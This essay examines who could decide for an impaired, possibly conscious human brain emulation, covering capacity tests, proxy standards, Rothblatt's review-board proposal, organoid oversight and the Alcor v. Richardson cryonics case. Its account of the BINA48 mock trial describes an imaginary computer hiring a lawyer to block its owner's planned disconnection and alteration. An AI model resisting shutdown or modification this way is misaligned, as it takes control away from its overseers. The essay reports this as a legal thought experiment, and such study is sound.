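# Who decides for a human brain emulation that cannot decide for itself

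## Emulations without capacity and the decisions others would have to make

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works and perhaps its experience. Writers also use the terms "whole brain emulation" and "mind uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. To do so, scientists would scan a donor's brain, turn the scan into software and run it on a very large computer. The scan would almost certainly destroy the brain, because the established methods for tracing single connections between nerve cells work on thin slices of preserved tissue.

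If the first attempts at emulation go badly, an emulation might have experiences and yet be too confused to judge whether it should keep running, be altered, be paused or cease to exist. Somebody else would then have to decide. The candidates, all familiar from medicine and law, are the donor's relatives, a court-appointed guardian, the donor herself through instructions she left behind, a review board, and an advocate with no stake in the outcome. No court has had to choose among them for an emulation, but courts and hospitals have done so for adults with dementia, patients who would never wake and children in drug trials, and people have sued on behalf of animals.

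### What an emulation is and how far the work has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the trace that the event left in the brain, or report that it had none. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot trained on a dead woman's letters generated a moving plea to stay switched on, the plea would mainly be evidence of how she wrote.

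Two of their other definitions could cover an emulation with considerable damage. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons, so a human model could lack more than 8 billion neurons and still qualify. They also set a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", which a model must meet to count as an emulation, and they stress that meeting it does not imply accuracy.

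Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small animals: the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording a brain at work is harder still, and no one has recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time.

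In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The company had connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, and the virtual fly walked, cleaned its head and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model covered over 125,000 neurons and came from work published in 2024, and that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reported that neuroscientists consulted by The Verge thought the evidence was too thin to support the claim. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, still maintained that the fly was conscious in a limited way.

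*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes what was measured in that fly from what the modellers supplied. The connectome showed only which cells connect and at how many points. Software guessed each cell's chemical transmitter from microscope images. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold, time constants and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure those cell by cell. When researchers tested the 2024 model's predictions on living flies, some held and some failed.

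Other projects are larger but no closer to copying an individual. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* described how a team used databases of cell types and connections to build a digital mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, that runs on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), this will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. It would not represent any particular person, and by the test of Zanichelli and colleagues it would be a simulation.

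In *how far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute estimated three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human one. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, wrote much the same in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Both forecasts draw on people who worked on that survey, so they count as one informed opinion.

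### Why the first human emulations might be impaired

The guesswork in the fly model would be worse in an emulation of a dead person. Electron microscopy, the standard way of mapping connections, shows very little of the chemistry that sets how strongly one neuron drives another and how easily each one fires. Modellers can recover some of these values by tuning the model until it matches recordings from the living brain. But recordings of single cells in humans come only from patients in clinical settings and cover tiny regions, and no more can be made once the donor has died. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that without recordings, modellers must infer the values from structure, which leaves many of them unconstrained. Most current models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits work. In living people, disorders of one such chemical, dopamine, accompany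 Parkinson's disease and psychosis. A human emulation could therefore have nearly the right wiring but badly wrong values, and nobody could tell from the scan alone how the errors would impair its mind.

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and former computational neuroscientist, surveyed the ethical problems of emulating human and animal brains in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). In an interview about the paper for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he warned that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". He said it might not be ethical for researchers to switch such emulations off, and he was unsure whether they could store them while trying to build a better version. He also argued that if it is unclear whether emulated people feel anything, it is better to assume that they do.

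This kind of duty of care falls most naturally on whoever made the emulation. But the duty does not specify what good care would be, and the maker may be the wrong party to decide that.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation that starts out impaired. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind scans thousands of volunteers and sets many parameters of its first human emulation, Emma, to the average across their brains. At first her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires. The engineers adjust her connections and parameters by trial and error. After the computational equivalent of several million years, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts in a broken stream. She becomes coherent after another million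 years or so of tinkering. The company deletes many copies of her during this process. Bradley and Saad count this as wrongful destruction, noting that it deleted many of them during the disordered stages, when Emma threatened nobody. They also count her confusion as one of the ways the company makes her suffer.

The story's figures are fictional, and nothing in neuroscience supports them. But judging by how modellers worked on the fly brain, the story is probably right that engineers would produce unhealthy emulations before a healthy one. Impairment would then be a normal stage of the work. Engineers might limit its effects by keeping early runs very short. Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems, but neither would do much for an emulation whose problem is confusion.

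Nobody in the story has authority to decide on Emma's behalf. A few employees voice ethical concerns, and they tend to leave the company. Nobody could look up what Emma would have wanted either, since she is a composite with no single donor. An emulation of one person, by contrast, comes with a past, a family and possibly a signed form, and these may conflict.

### Ruth's emulation

In a hypothetical case, Ruth died of cancer at 71, and a laboratory scanned her brain with her written consent. She wrote on the consent form, "if I am confused and suffering, do not keep me running". Her emulation recognises her husband's voice and speaks in fragments, but it cannot retain an explanation for even a minute. It shows signs of distress for a third of its running time.

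Her husband wants the emulation to continue, her brother wants it deleted, and the laboratory, which owns the hardware, proposes a modification that would reduce the distress but may erase memories.

We assume here that the emulation may be conscious. If it certainly were not, the dispute would be about property and the family's feelings. The emulation shows no signs of distress for two thirds of its running time, which could mean contentment, blankness, or distress that it has no means of showing.

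### Capacity, one decision at a time

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when the decision falls due. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, set out the usual four tests:

- understanding: the person grasps what the information means;
- appreciation: she sees that it applies to her;
- reasoning: she can weigh one option, or one consequence, against another;
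- expressing a choice: she can communicate a choice and stay consistent in it.

Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. Someone who understands that a drug trial assigns treatments at random might compare it to tossing a coin, but she appreciates this only if she knows that she herself may get the placebo.

To have capacity to decide on the laboratory's proposal, Ruth's emulation would have to understand that the change could bring calm but also the loss of memories. It would have to appreciate that it is an emulation, running on a computer after Ruth's death, which no patient has ever had to grasp. If it believed it was in a hospital bed, it would fail this test however well it followed the words, and correcting the belief might frighten it badly. It would also have to reason about the choice by keeping both the calm and the lost memories in mind, which is close to impossible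 for anyone who loses an explanation within a minute. Expressing a choice is the only test it seems able to pass, since a fragment of speech can be enough. On these facts, the emulation lacks capacity to decide on the modification.

That finding does not carry over to other decisions. Largent and colleagues advise against ending a sentence with "capacity", as in "she lacks capacity", because the statement is useful only if it names the decision. Someone with dementia may be able to agree to an interview about her day centre but not to a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug. Assessors may also set a higher standard when the risks are higher. A diagnosis or a low score on a memory test is not enough to establish that someone lacks capacity for a particular decision.

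Choosing who should decide often requires less capacity than making the other decisions. Largent and colleagues note that a person who cannot consent to a study may still be able to name someone to consent for her. This is probably because trust rests on long acquaintance, which can outlast the ability to take in anything new. Ruth's emulation might be able to make this choice, but recognising the husband's voice would not be enough, since people also recognise voices they have good reason to avoid. An assessor would want it to give the same name on several occasions, with the brother's offered as well, and to show some sign of understanding that this person will make decisions for it. If it passed by naming the husband, his authority would come from the emulation's own choice, which is a better foundation than kinship.

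Help can change the result of a capacity assessment. Largent and colleagues cite a trial in which a memory and organisational aid improved the ability of people with Alzheimer's disease to consent to research. A laboratory could go further with an emulation by saving its state and asking each question from the same starting point, so that no fatigue builds up. But the same technique would let an interested party repeat a question until it got the answer it wanted, then keep only that run. The assessment would be worth little unless someone outside the laboratory could see the record of every run.

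A person who lacks capacity can still assent, which means simply agreeing, or dissent, which means simply objecting. Largent and colleagues hold that in research a sustained objection should usually be decisive, even when someone else has consented, and that the person need not give a reason or show any understanding. They allow narrow exceptions, such as when the study offers a benefit available nowhere else. They also warn that it may be hard to tell an objection from a symptom. A patient who walks out of the room may be refusing, or may be agitated and in need of treatment. The distress of Ruth's emulation is similarly ambiguous. It might be an objection to running at all, an objection to something in its surroundings that a technician could change in an afternoon, or the effect of a badly set parameter.

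### Continue, modify, pause or delete

Whoever decides for the emulation has four courses open, and they differ most in how far anyone could later take them back.

| Decision | What happens | What others can undo later | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The emulation goes on running as it is | The decision itself, at any moment | Distress it has already felt |
| Modify | The laboratory changes its parameters or structure | The change, if a complete copy from before survives | Whatever the altered emulation has since lived through |
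| Pause | It stops, with its full state saved | The stop, for as long as the saved state lasts | Time lost with people who go on ageing |
| Delete | The laboratory destroys every running and stored copy | Nothing | The loss of the emulation |

Continuing is the only one of the four options that is sure to prolong the present distress, though it looks cautious because it leaves the other three open. Restoring an earlier copy would remove the memory of a bad week, but the week would still have happened. Continuing is also expensive. The Allen Institute article puts the computing needed for a human emulation at something like an entire data centre, so the husband is asking the laboratory to keep paying for computing on that scale.

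A laboratory could in principle reverse a modification by restoring a copy of the emulation saved beforehand. Suppose that a year after the change, the emulation is calm but no longer knows the husband. Restoring the old copy would bring back both the memories and the distress. It would also end the calm emulation, which by then has lived a year of its own, so an early reversal would do less harm than a late one.

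Pausing an emulation has no close equivalent in medicine. A sedated patient keeps ageing and her illness keeps advancing, so a doctor's decision to wait is itself a treatment decision with its own risks. A paused emulation would resume from exactly the state in which it stopped, having felt nothing in between. This removes much of the pressure on relatives and doctors to choose quickly, and it allows time for a court hearing or for better science. But because a paused emulation can't suffer or complain, a laboratory that set no review date could leave it paused for decades, until the company or the storage failed and the emulation was lost without anyone having decided to delete it.

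Deletion is final for this emulation, but perhaps Ruth could be emulated again. If the laboratory still held the raw scan, it could build another emulation, which would start from the scan and know nothing of what the first one went through. The scan would be hard to keep, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, and a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.

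Sandberg said in the Live Science interview that death is bad partly because it irreversibly stops experience and identity, and that emulations could undergo "partial deaths" that seem less bad, such as being destroyed and then restored from a backup that lacks the latest memories. A modification that erases memories is a similar partial death, and how bad it is depends on how much memory it erases.

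### The standards for deciding, and the difference between deciding and representing

A proxy, which American writers call a "surrogate", is anyone with authority to decide for a person who lacks capacity. In *Consent for others*, the philosopher Anthony Wrigley describes the guidance available to a proxy. An advance directive is a record of a person's wishes, made while she has capacity and meant to apply once she has lost it. Under substituted judgment, the proxy tries to make the decision the person would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what is best for the person overall, and may consider her known values but need not follow them.

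A directive can be too specific to fit what actually happens, or too general for anyone to tell what it requires. Ruth's sentence has some of both faults. She named the condition, confusion together with suffering, but not how much suffering. She wrote "do not keep me running", which a pause would satisfy as well as a deletion. She did not foresee a treatment that might end the suffering but leave the confusion. The brother, who relies on the form, must also assume that the donor's instructions bind the emulation, which is open to dispute.

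Proxies often apply the other two standards in sequence. Largent and colleagues say a proxy should begin with substituted judgment, based on the person's express wishes or how she acted in similar circumstances, and turn to best interests only when that evidence runs out. Ruth's family could ask how she faced her cancer treatment, although relatives often guess wrongly what a person would have said. Emma has no earlier self to consult, so best interests would be the only standard available. Wrigley reports that philosophers disagree about which standard should take priority.

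A person's earlier wishes can also conflict with her present welfare. Wrigley explains this conflict using Ronald Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, which concern how life feels at the moment, and critical interests, which concern living by one's values. A person can have a critical interest in avoiding an end she considered undignified, even when she can no longer understand what she feared. The laboratory's modification would serve the emulation's experiential interests, but it might damage its critical interests if Ruth valued her memories more than her comfort. Deletion might honour a critical interest, but it would also end whatever the emulation enjoys in its calmer hours.

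Unlike a proxy, an independent advocate cannot consent or refuse on behalf of the person who lacks capacity. The advocate, who has no stake in the outcome, represents her by finding out what she seems to want, putting her side to whoever decides, and objecting if they ignore it. Relatives can easily fall between the two roles. As Wrigley notes, a family member without legal authority offers advice, and those in charge of the treatment decide how much weight to give it. Ruth's husband may think of himself as her proxy but turn out to be only a witness to her wishes and, unlike an independent advocate, he has a great deal to lose.

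The laboratory is in the most awkward position. Like a medical team, it knows better than anyone what the modification would do. But Wrigley points out that most treatment decisions require understanding the patient's values as well as the medicine. He also thinks a medical team would be unlikely to withdraw life-sustaining treatment without some further approval, because the decision is so morally serious. The laboratory has no special knowledge of Ruth's values, and it has its own interests, including running costs, its research and its reputation. It also has more power over the emulation than a hospital has over a patient, because it owns the machine the emulation runs on and could carry out any of the four decisions at any time unless a rule required it to ask first.

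## Martine Rothblatt's proposal that a review board or guardian consent for a digital mind

Martine Rothblatt proposed that a review board make the decision instead of the laboratory. She is an American lawyer and entrepreneur who founded Terasem, a movement that hopes to achieve immortality through technology. Her proposal appeared in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published in 2011. She mainly discusses whether anyone may create a digital mind at all, since the mind cannot consent to its own creation. She says much less about what happens afterwards, but parts of her answer apply there too.

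Rothblatt discusses "mindclones" rather than brain emulations. Software that she calls "mindware" would build a mindclone from a "mindfile", a large store of recorded personal data about one individual, without a brain scan. By the distinction that Zanichelli and colleagues draw, a mindclone would be a simulation, so there would be less reason to think it conscious than there would be for an accurate emulation. But her case for letting someone else consent applies to any mind that may be conscious and cannot consent for itself, however it was made.

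### From a newborn's parents to a committee

Rothblatt argues by analogy with medicine, where someone else may consent to treatment for a patient who can't, and parents may agree even to an experimental treatment for their newborn. She requires that the person consenting have the patient's best interests in mind and not care mainly about the experiment's success. She claims that institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people before it begins, already give this kind of consent for those who cannot, and concludes that a responsible committee could consent to the "birth" of a mindclone. Later in the essay she adds a "certified cyberpsychiatrist" and an attorney as possible guardians, and says the guardian may impose conditions.

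Unlike the newborn in this analogy, whose parents are choosing a treatment for her, a mindclone awaiting approval does not exist yet, so the committee would have nobody to treat. Rothblatt replies that no child consents to being born either, and that the parents consent implicitly on the child's behalf. That seems a strained description of having children, because parents who conceive a child are making their own decision, for which they later answer to the child and to the law.

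The analogy works better for the decision she hardly discusses, which is what to do once Ruth's emulation is running. The emulation then resembles the newborn fairly closely, because it already exists, something is wrong with it, and somebody has to choose what to do. But Ruth left a signed form, whereas a newborn has no past wishes to consult. Parents also usually live with the results of their choice for years, which gives them a reason to choose carefully that committee members lack.

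### Consciousness in approved stages

Rothblatt wants developers to put off creating a conscious subject for as long as they can. She describes four stages:

1. Engineers build software that can reason, including about moral questions, but has no self-awareness. They run many simulations until its reasoning matches that of the original person.
2. They add feelings and emotions that end in a "black box". Instruments would register the feelings, but nobody would be there to feel them.
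3. They add the person's memories and habits of thought.
4. They join the three parts with a "consciousness bridge". Only then does the experiment have a sentient subject.

Developers would need approval before activating the bridge and would ask for it in small steps. Rothblatt compares this to drug testing, in which a healthy volunteer first takes a very small dose for a short time. The first request might be to connect a small part of each module briefly. If that trial caused no pain or fear, they could ask for a longer and fuller one. Eventually they would have a safe procedure for waking a mindclone permanently, much as doctors have procedures for bringing patients out of induced comas.

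The safety of the second stage depends on a disputed claim about pain. Rothblatt draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the view that a being can't suffer until it has a self. Pain may occur without one, but she calls it "an autonomic hurt". If this view is wrong, the engineers would be causing real suffering in the second stage, before she requires approval. The view would also be dangerous for impaired emulations. Ruth's emulation has at best a patchy sense of who it is, so a board that accepted Rothblatt's account could discount its distress because it is confused.

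Most of this staging would be impossible with a brain emulation. A copy of a brain has no separate modules for reasoning, feeling and memory, because the same circuits contribute to all three. A laboratory could still emulate a single region first, or run the whole brain for a second and then for a minute. A board could therefore limit how long an emulation is conscious, but it would have much less control over how much of the mind becomes conscious.

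Rothblatt expects that developers will still create "some tortured minds" by accident, just as some drugs prove dangerous only after regulators have approved them. If test equipment shows a serious problem, she wants the mindclone put promptly into "sleep-mode" so that it does not suffer. The same pause would work just as well for an emulation. She doesn't explain who would decide when to wake the mind, or what should happen if nobody finds a treatment. She says only that researchers should manage the subject "gracefully" at the end of an experiment or continue its virtual life, and a laboratory could describe deletion as graceful.

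She also doubts that the first mindclones will have this protection. She predicts that regulators will see "just code", with no sentience to worry about, until digital minds have argued persuasively in interviews and in court. She thinks the ethics of having developed them will be moot by then, but the question would still matter for a damaged mind left over from the early trials. If Rothblatt is right about the order of events, review boards would be introduced only after the period in which impaired minds are most likely.

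### Whether the donor's consent is enough

Rothblatt's second argument would make the board unnecessary for mindclones. She holds that a mindclone and its biological original are the same person, so the original's request to create the mindclone is sufficient consent. She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery. People may alter their own faces as often as they like, provided no doctor has to harm them without some benefit in return, and in mindcloning they alter their own minds. In her view, any pain or fear the mindclone feels happens to a person who already existed and chose the risk. She would still require review boards for "bemans", her word for digital minds with no human original.

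Terasem collects mindfiles from volunteers. Its consent form, which Rothblatt quoted in a 2012 paper, describes the resulting minds as independent persons. On that view, the donor has agreed to let others use her data to create another person, who has not agreed to anything. Terasem has also asked volunteers whether they consent to being revived as a digital consciousness, and whether it may later move them into a new body. A donor who answers yes to both has still not said what she wants if the revival goes badly.

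The two views lead to different answers about who may decide later.

| Situation | If donor and digital mind are one person | If they are two persons |
|---|---|---|
| The digital mind has capacity | Both can speak for the same person, and they may disagree | It decides for itself |
| It lacks capacity, and the donor is alive and has capacity | The donor decides, as she would about her own treatment | It needs a proxy, and the donor is one candidate |
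| It lacks capacity, and the donor is dead | The donor's instructions count as its own | Her instructions are evidence of what it might want |

Under the surgery comparison, the donor has less power than Rothblatt seems to assume. A patient who agreed to two operations may refuse the second after waking from the first. If the mindclone is the same person as the donor, a mindclone that asks to be shut down is like a patient who has changed her mind, and the donor's earlier request does not settle whether to keep it running.

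An emulation would have a better claim than a mindclone to be the same person as its donor, because it would copy memories that nobody ever recorded. Rothblatt imagines people living alongside their mindclones, but an emulation's donor would probably be dead. Ruth's case therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the question is how far a dead woman's sentence binds the emulation. If the sentence is not binding, the emulation needs a proxy, and Rothblatt's first candidate is the review board.

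### Approving a study and consenting for its subject

Review boards do not currently do the job Rothblatt assigns them. In American research on children, a board must normally approve the study, and a parent must then give permission for the individual child. The board checks what the researchers will tell the parents and may decide that one parent's signature is enough. In some low-risk studies it can waive parental permission, but the research then goes ahead without permission; the board does not give it on the child's behalf.

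The board also applies a different test from the one Rothblatt sets for a guardian. American regulations require it to ask whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. A board can therefore properly approve research that does not benefit its subjects, while a guardian who considered only her ward's interests might properly refuse the same study.

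Suppose a laboratory plans to run twenty emulations and proposes to pause any that shows distress for more than a quarter of its running time. A board could examine that rule before the first emulation starts, and might insist on a lower limit. Ruth's emulation would exceed the limit, and the laboratory would pause it. Its distress begins whenever a technician changes the simulated lighting, but nobody has the job of noticing this. Boards check on studies under way and can halt them, but they rely heavily on what researchers report. A representative would watch this one emulation, ask about the lighting and object to a pause that a simple repair could have prevented.

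A legislature could give one committee both jobs. The members would know the science and have less at stake than a grieving family. But they would have to judge whether Ruth's emulation should leave a study they had approved, and withdrawing it might look like admitting a mistake.

Rothblatt's other two guardians are a psychiatrist and an attorney. A psychiatrist could assess the emulation's capacity and might explain its distress, but one who was also treating it would be judging her own treatment. An attorney comes closest to representing an individual, but attorneys ordinarily act on a client's instructions, and Ruth's emulation can't give any that last longer than a minute. Either could serve as its guardian only if some authority appointed them to decide, because their professional qualifications alone don't entitle them to do so.

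### The mock trial of BINA48

In September 2003, a mock trial at a meeting of the International Bar Association in San Francisco tested whether a computer could have a lawyer. The plaintiff was BINA48, an imaginary computer that the Exabit Corporation had trained to answer customer-service calls. In the scenario, BINA48 learns that Exabit plans to disconnect it and change its hardware and software, which would change its personality. It emails several attorneys asking for help and offers to pay from the more than $10,000 it has earned answering questions online. Rothblatt argued the computer's case and, according to *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, also organised the trial.

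She asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop Exabit from acting while the dispute continued. Rothblatt recounts in *Plaintiff's Brief* (2006) that the petition alleged battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress and, as an alternative, animal cruelty. The first two claims require the victim to be a person. Animal cruelty does not, but prosecutors normally enforce cruelty laws, so that claim might not have let BINA48 sue. The petition also argued that money could not make up for the loss of awareness, and that Exabit would lose little by waiting because BINA48 was still doing its work.

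The company's counsel argued that a computer can only simulate feelings, the Law Gazette reported at the time. The audience acted as the jury and voted for the injunction, but Joseph McMenamin, who acted as judge, refused to grant it. He ruled that BINA48 lacked standing, the right to sue over an issue because it affects you directly. He then suspended his order until a higher court could hear an appeal. In Rothblatt's account, this effectively gave BINA48, in the meantime, the protection it had asked for.

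Rothblatt's authority to speak for the computer BINA48 depended on the point in dispute. A lawyer normally gets her authority from the client who hires her. If BINA48 was Exabit's property, it could not hire anyone, and the money in its account was arguably Exabit's too. The court would have had to accept that BINA48 could be a victim before anyone could argue on its behalf that it was one.

Terasem held further hearings on the same scenario. In Florida in December 2005, the judge, David Silverman, said he too would have to deny standing until voters accepted machine consciousness and the law changed to match. In a later hearing, the judge could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious or even competent to assist in its own case, and appointed three experts in artificial intelligence to examine it.

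Mock trials have no legal force, and an audience that came to hear about the rights of computers is a poor guide to how real jurors would vote. But the obstacle these trials revealed would be worse for Ruth's emulation. BINA48 could write an email and choose a lawyer, while an emulation that speaks in fragments would need somebody to come forward without being asked, and the law of "next friends" limits which outsiders may do that.

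McMenamin's suspended order suggests a sensible first step for a real court, which could forbid any irreversible act before deciding who may represent the emulation. Keeping BINA48 safe meant keeping it running, but a court could protect Ruth's emulation by ordering it paused, which would preserve it without prolonging its distress.

### What committees now do for human brain tissue

Committees already oversee research on neural organoids, which might someday produce a human-derived subject unable to speak for itself. These organoids are balls of brain tissue, typically the size of a lentil, that scientists grow from human stem cells. Researchers can join several into "assembloids" or transplant them into animals' brains. Two expert groups have recently considered how to govern this work.

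Stanford University's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of a November 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, describes how American institutions currently divide research oversight. Review boards oversee the protection of human subjects and consent procedures, animal care committees protect laboratory animals, and at some institutions a third committee considers the ethics of stem cell research. These bodies all react to proposals that researchers submit, and none can track how advances across many laboratories might together create a new ethical problem.

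Today's organoids can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. The Stanford University report concludes that organoids are unlikely to be conscious, partly because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that scientists think consciousness requires in mammals. It adds that researchers increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient. That trend counts against Rothblatt's claim that most animals have no self to suffer, and against her confidence that the second stage of a mindclone would be harmless.

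Several participants wanted to start monitoring organoids before anyone has firm evidence of sentience. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience and tracking capabilities such as responses to stimuli. They also suggested that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a full ethical review instead of a simple report. A human brain emulation would meet any trigger based on size or complexity the first time it ran, so a useful trigger for emulations would have to concern what happens to them, such as a rise in distress or a planned modification.

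Participants at the conference proposed five functions for an international system: monitoring new developments, bringing interested parties together, writing guidance, advising local committees and engaging the public. The conference did not choose an organisation to carry them out, and none of them involves representing a particular organoid or deciding on its behalf.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (May 2026) makes nine recommendations for Britain. The Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material that scientists create from human cells outside the body, so no regulator has clear responsibility for organoids, and local institutions make most decisions with little guidance. But the Council thinks a new statute would be premature, because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. It recommends best-practice guidance, records of all organoid research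 at each institution, and continuing review of whether the law should change. The gap in the Act would matter for emulations too, because the Act would probably cover a brain that a British laboratory cut up and scanned, but not the resulting software, which contains no tissue.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also wants institutions to review what they tell tissue donors. Laboratories can store stem cells for years, so a donor who gave broad consent may never have imagined that researchers would grow brain tissue from her cells. Ruth's consent form has the same weakness, since neither she nor the laboratory could have known what her emulation would be like. But the Council treats consent as a way to protect the donor's own choices. Unlike Rothblatt, who makes this argument for mindclones, it does not suggest that a donor can consent to whatever the tissue might one day feel.

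The Council's summary of its recommendations does not propose a named representative for an organoid. This is weak evidence against appointing one for an emulation, because both groups think that today's organoids probably have no experiences, so a representative would have no wishes to discover and no distress to report. The groups are asking how anyone would know when an organoid had begun to have experiences, whereas in Ruth's case we have assumed that the emulation may already have them.

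### A review board for Ruth's emulation

Under Rothblatt's scheme, Ruth's emulation would be in sleep-mode by now, because distress for a third of its running time is surely the kind of serious problem Rothblatt has in mind. The husband would lose its company, and the emulation would lose its calmer hours, but nobody would have done anything irreversible.

The laboratory would then ask the board to approve its modification. The board could require a complete copy of the emulation beforehand, limit the first altered run to an hour, and have an outside observer measure whether the distress fell. It could also forbid deletion while the family's dispute continued. But somebody would still have to decide whether calm is worth the lost memories for this emulation, and technical evidence alone cannot settle that. Rothblatt's own condition bars the laboratory from deciding, because it has too much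 interest in the experiment's success. She gives relatives no part in the decision, although her analogy with a newborn's parents would suggest starting with the family.

Rothblatt's two accounts of consent would both support the pause, but they differ on what comes next. If Ruth and the emulation are one person, what Ruth wrote on the form is the patient's own refusal, and nobody should resume the emulation in its present state. A trial of the modification might still be acceptable, since she refused to go on "confused and suffering" and the treatment could end the suffering. If they are two persons, Ruth's statement is only evidence, and a guardian could restart the emulation in its own interest despite what she wrote.

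The proposal would work better if the board set the conditions for every run and kept the power to order a pause, while one person from outside the laboratory decided for this emulation within those limits. Rothblatt does not say who would appoint that person, or whether Ruth's husband or brother could be chosen.

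## Relatives' authority after legal death in Alcor v. Richardson

When a patient cannot decide for herself, doctors usually turn to her husband or another close relative. But Ruth is legally dead, and the law gives relatives of the dead different powers from relatives of patients. In the nearest real case, a pharmacist in Iowa paid to have his head frozen in the hope that future doctors could revive him, but his brother and sister buried him instead.

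### Orville Richardson's arrangement and his burial

Orville Richardson, born in 1927, was a widower with no children. In 2004 he joined the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a non-profit organisation that stores its members' bodies or heads at very low temperatures after legal death. According to Mansfield (2010), the Iowa Court of Appeals opinion in *Alcor Life Extension Foundation v. Richardson*, Orville signed papers on 15 December 2004 donating his remains to Alcor, which was to freeze his head and cremate the rest. Mansfield gives his payment as $53,500, but Alcor's *Iowa Court of Appeals Upholds Cryopreservation Wishes* (2010) lists $20,000 for life membership and $50,000 for the preservation. Alcor held the $50,000 in a separate account and paid him the interest.

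By the autumn of 2007 Orville had dementia and could no longer live alone. On 5 May 2008, a court gave his brother David and sister Darlene control of his money as co-conservators, and also made Darlene his guardian. That month they found an uncashed cheque from Alcor among his papers and asked for a new one. Alcor sent nearly $5,000, with a letter on headed paper that described its mission.

Orville died on 19 February 2009 without a will. David and Darlene had him embalmed and buried two days later without telling Alcor. Alcor learned of the death in April, when David wrote to ask for a refund of about $50,000 because his brother "obviously did not utilize this service".

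Alcor demanded the remains and went to court when the siblings refused. The siblings said they had never seen a contract, but they admitted that Orville had told them he wanted his head frozen and that they had tried to talk him out of it.

### The lower court's refusal and the appeal

Two Iowa statutes favoured different sides. The Final Disposition Act, in force since July 2008, sets out who controls a dead person's remains. The Iowa Legislature's *Final disposition of remains* puts first a designee whom the person named in a formal declaration, then the spouse, children, parents, grandchildren and siblings, in that order. The Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, Iowa's version of a model law on organ and body donation, lets people donate their bodies for transplantation, therapy, research or education, and relatives cannot revoke such a gift after the donor's death.

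Judge John Linn applied the Final Disposition Act and refused Alcor's request. Orville had signed his papers before the Act came into force, so they could not make Alcor his designee, and control passed to his siblings. Linn also thought he had no power to make them consent to a disinterment, because compelled consent is not consent. The ruling seems to date from 15 July 2009, although Mansfield gives 15 June. The Hawkeye's *Judge denies request for man's remains* (2009), published on 16 July, reported that Linn had ruled the day before, and Alcor also gives 15 July.

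On 12 May 2010, the appeal court reversed Linn's decision. Mansfield first had to decide whether Orville had made a gift, since Orville had paid Alcor for a service that he hoped would benefit him. Mansfield had doubts but accepted that it was a gift. The papers described a donation for research, and the Act allows reasonable payment for preserving a body part. Also, when a transfer doesn't count as a gift, it is usually because the giver was paid, and Orville was not. Alcor qualified as an "appropriate person for research", so it could accept the gift.

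Once the arrangement counted as a gift, the siblings' place on the list no longer helped them, because the gift statute ranks the recipient's rights above everyone else's and takes precedence over the Final Disposition Act.

Orville's body was still buried, and Iowa issued disinterment permits only for autopsy or reburial. Mansfield read "reburial" to include any lawful and permanent disposition of remains, including frozen storage. He also held that a court can order people to sign a consent, just as it can order them to sign a deed. He thought such an order was fair here, chiefly because Orville's wishes were clear and his siblings had known of his plan when they buried him.

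The siblings argued that the head had been buried too long to be worth freezing. Mansfield declined to rule on this because doing so would require scientific and philosophical judgments that the court was not prepared to make. Cryonics Archive's *Complete List of Non-Confidential Cryopreserved Alcor Patients* records that Alcor received Orville on 3 September 2010, more than 18 months after his death. Alcor says its procedures should begin within minutes of death, but it went ahead because Orville had asked it to preserve any remains whatsoever.

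Mansfield could leave the philosophical questions aside because the legal dispute was about where to put a body. A judge in Ruth's case would find it harder to ignore those questions, since her emulation might be suffering during the proceedings.

### A wife whose written wishes did not bind her husband

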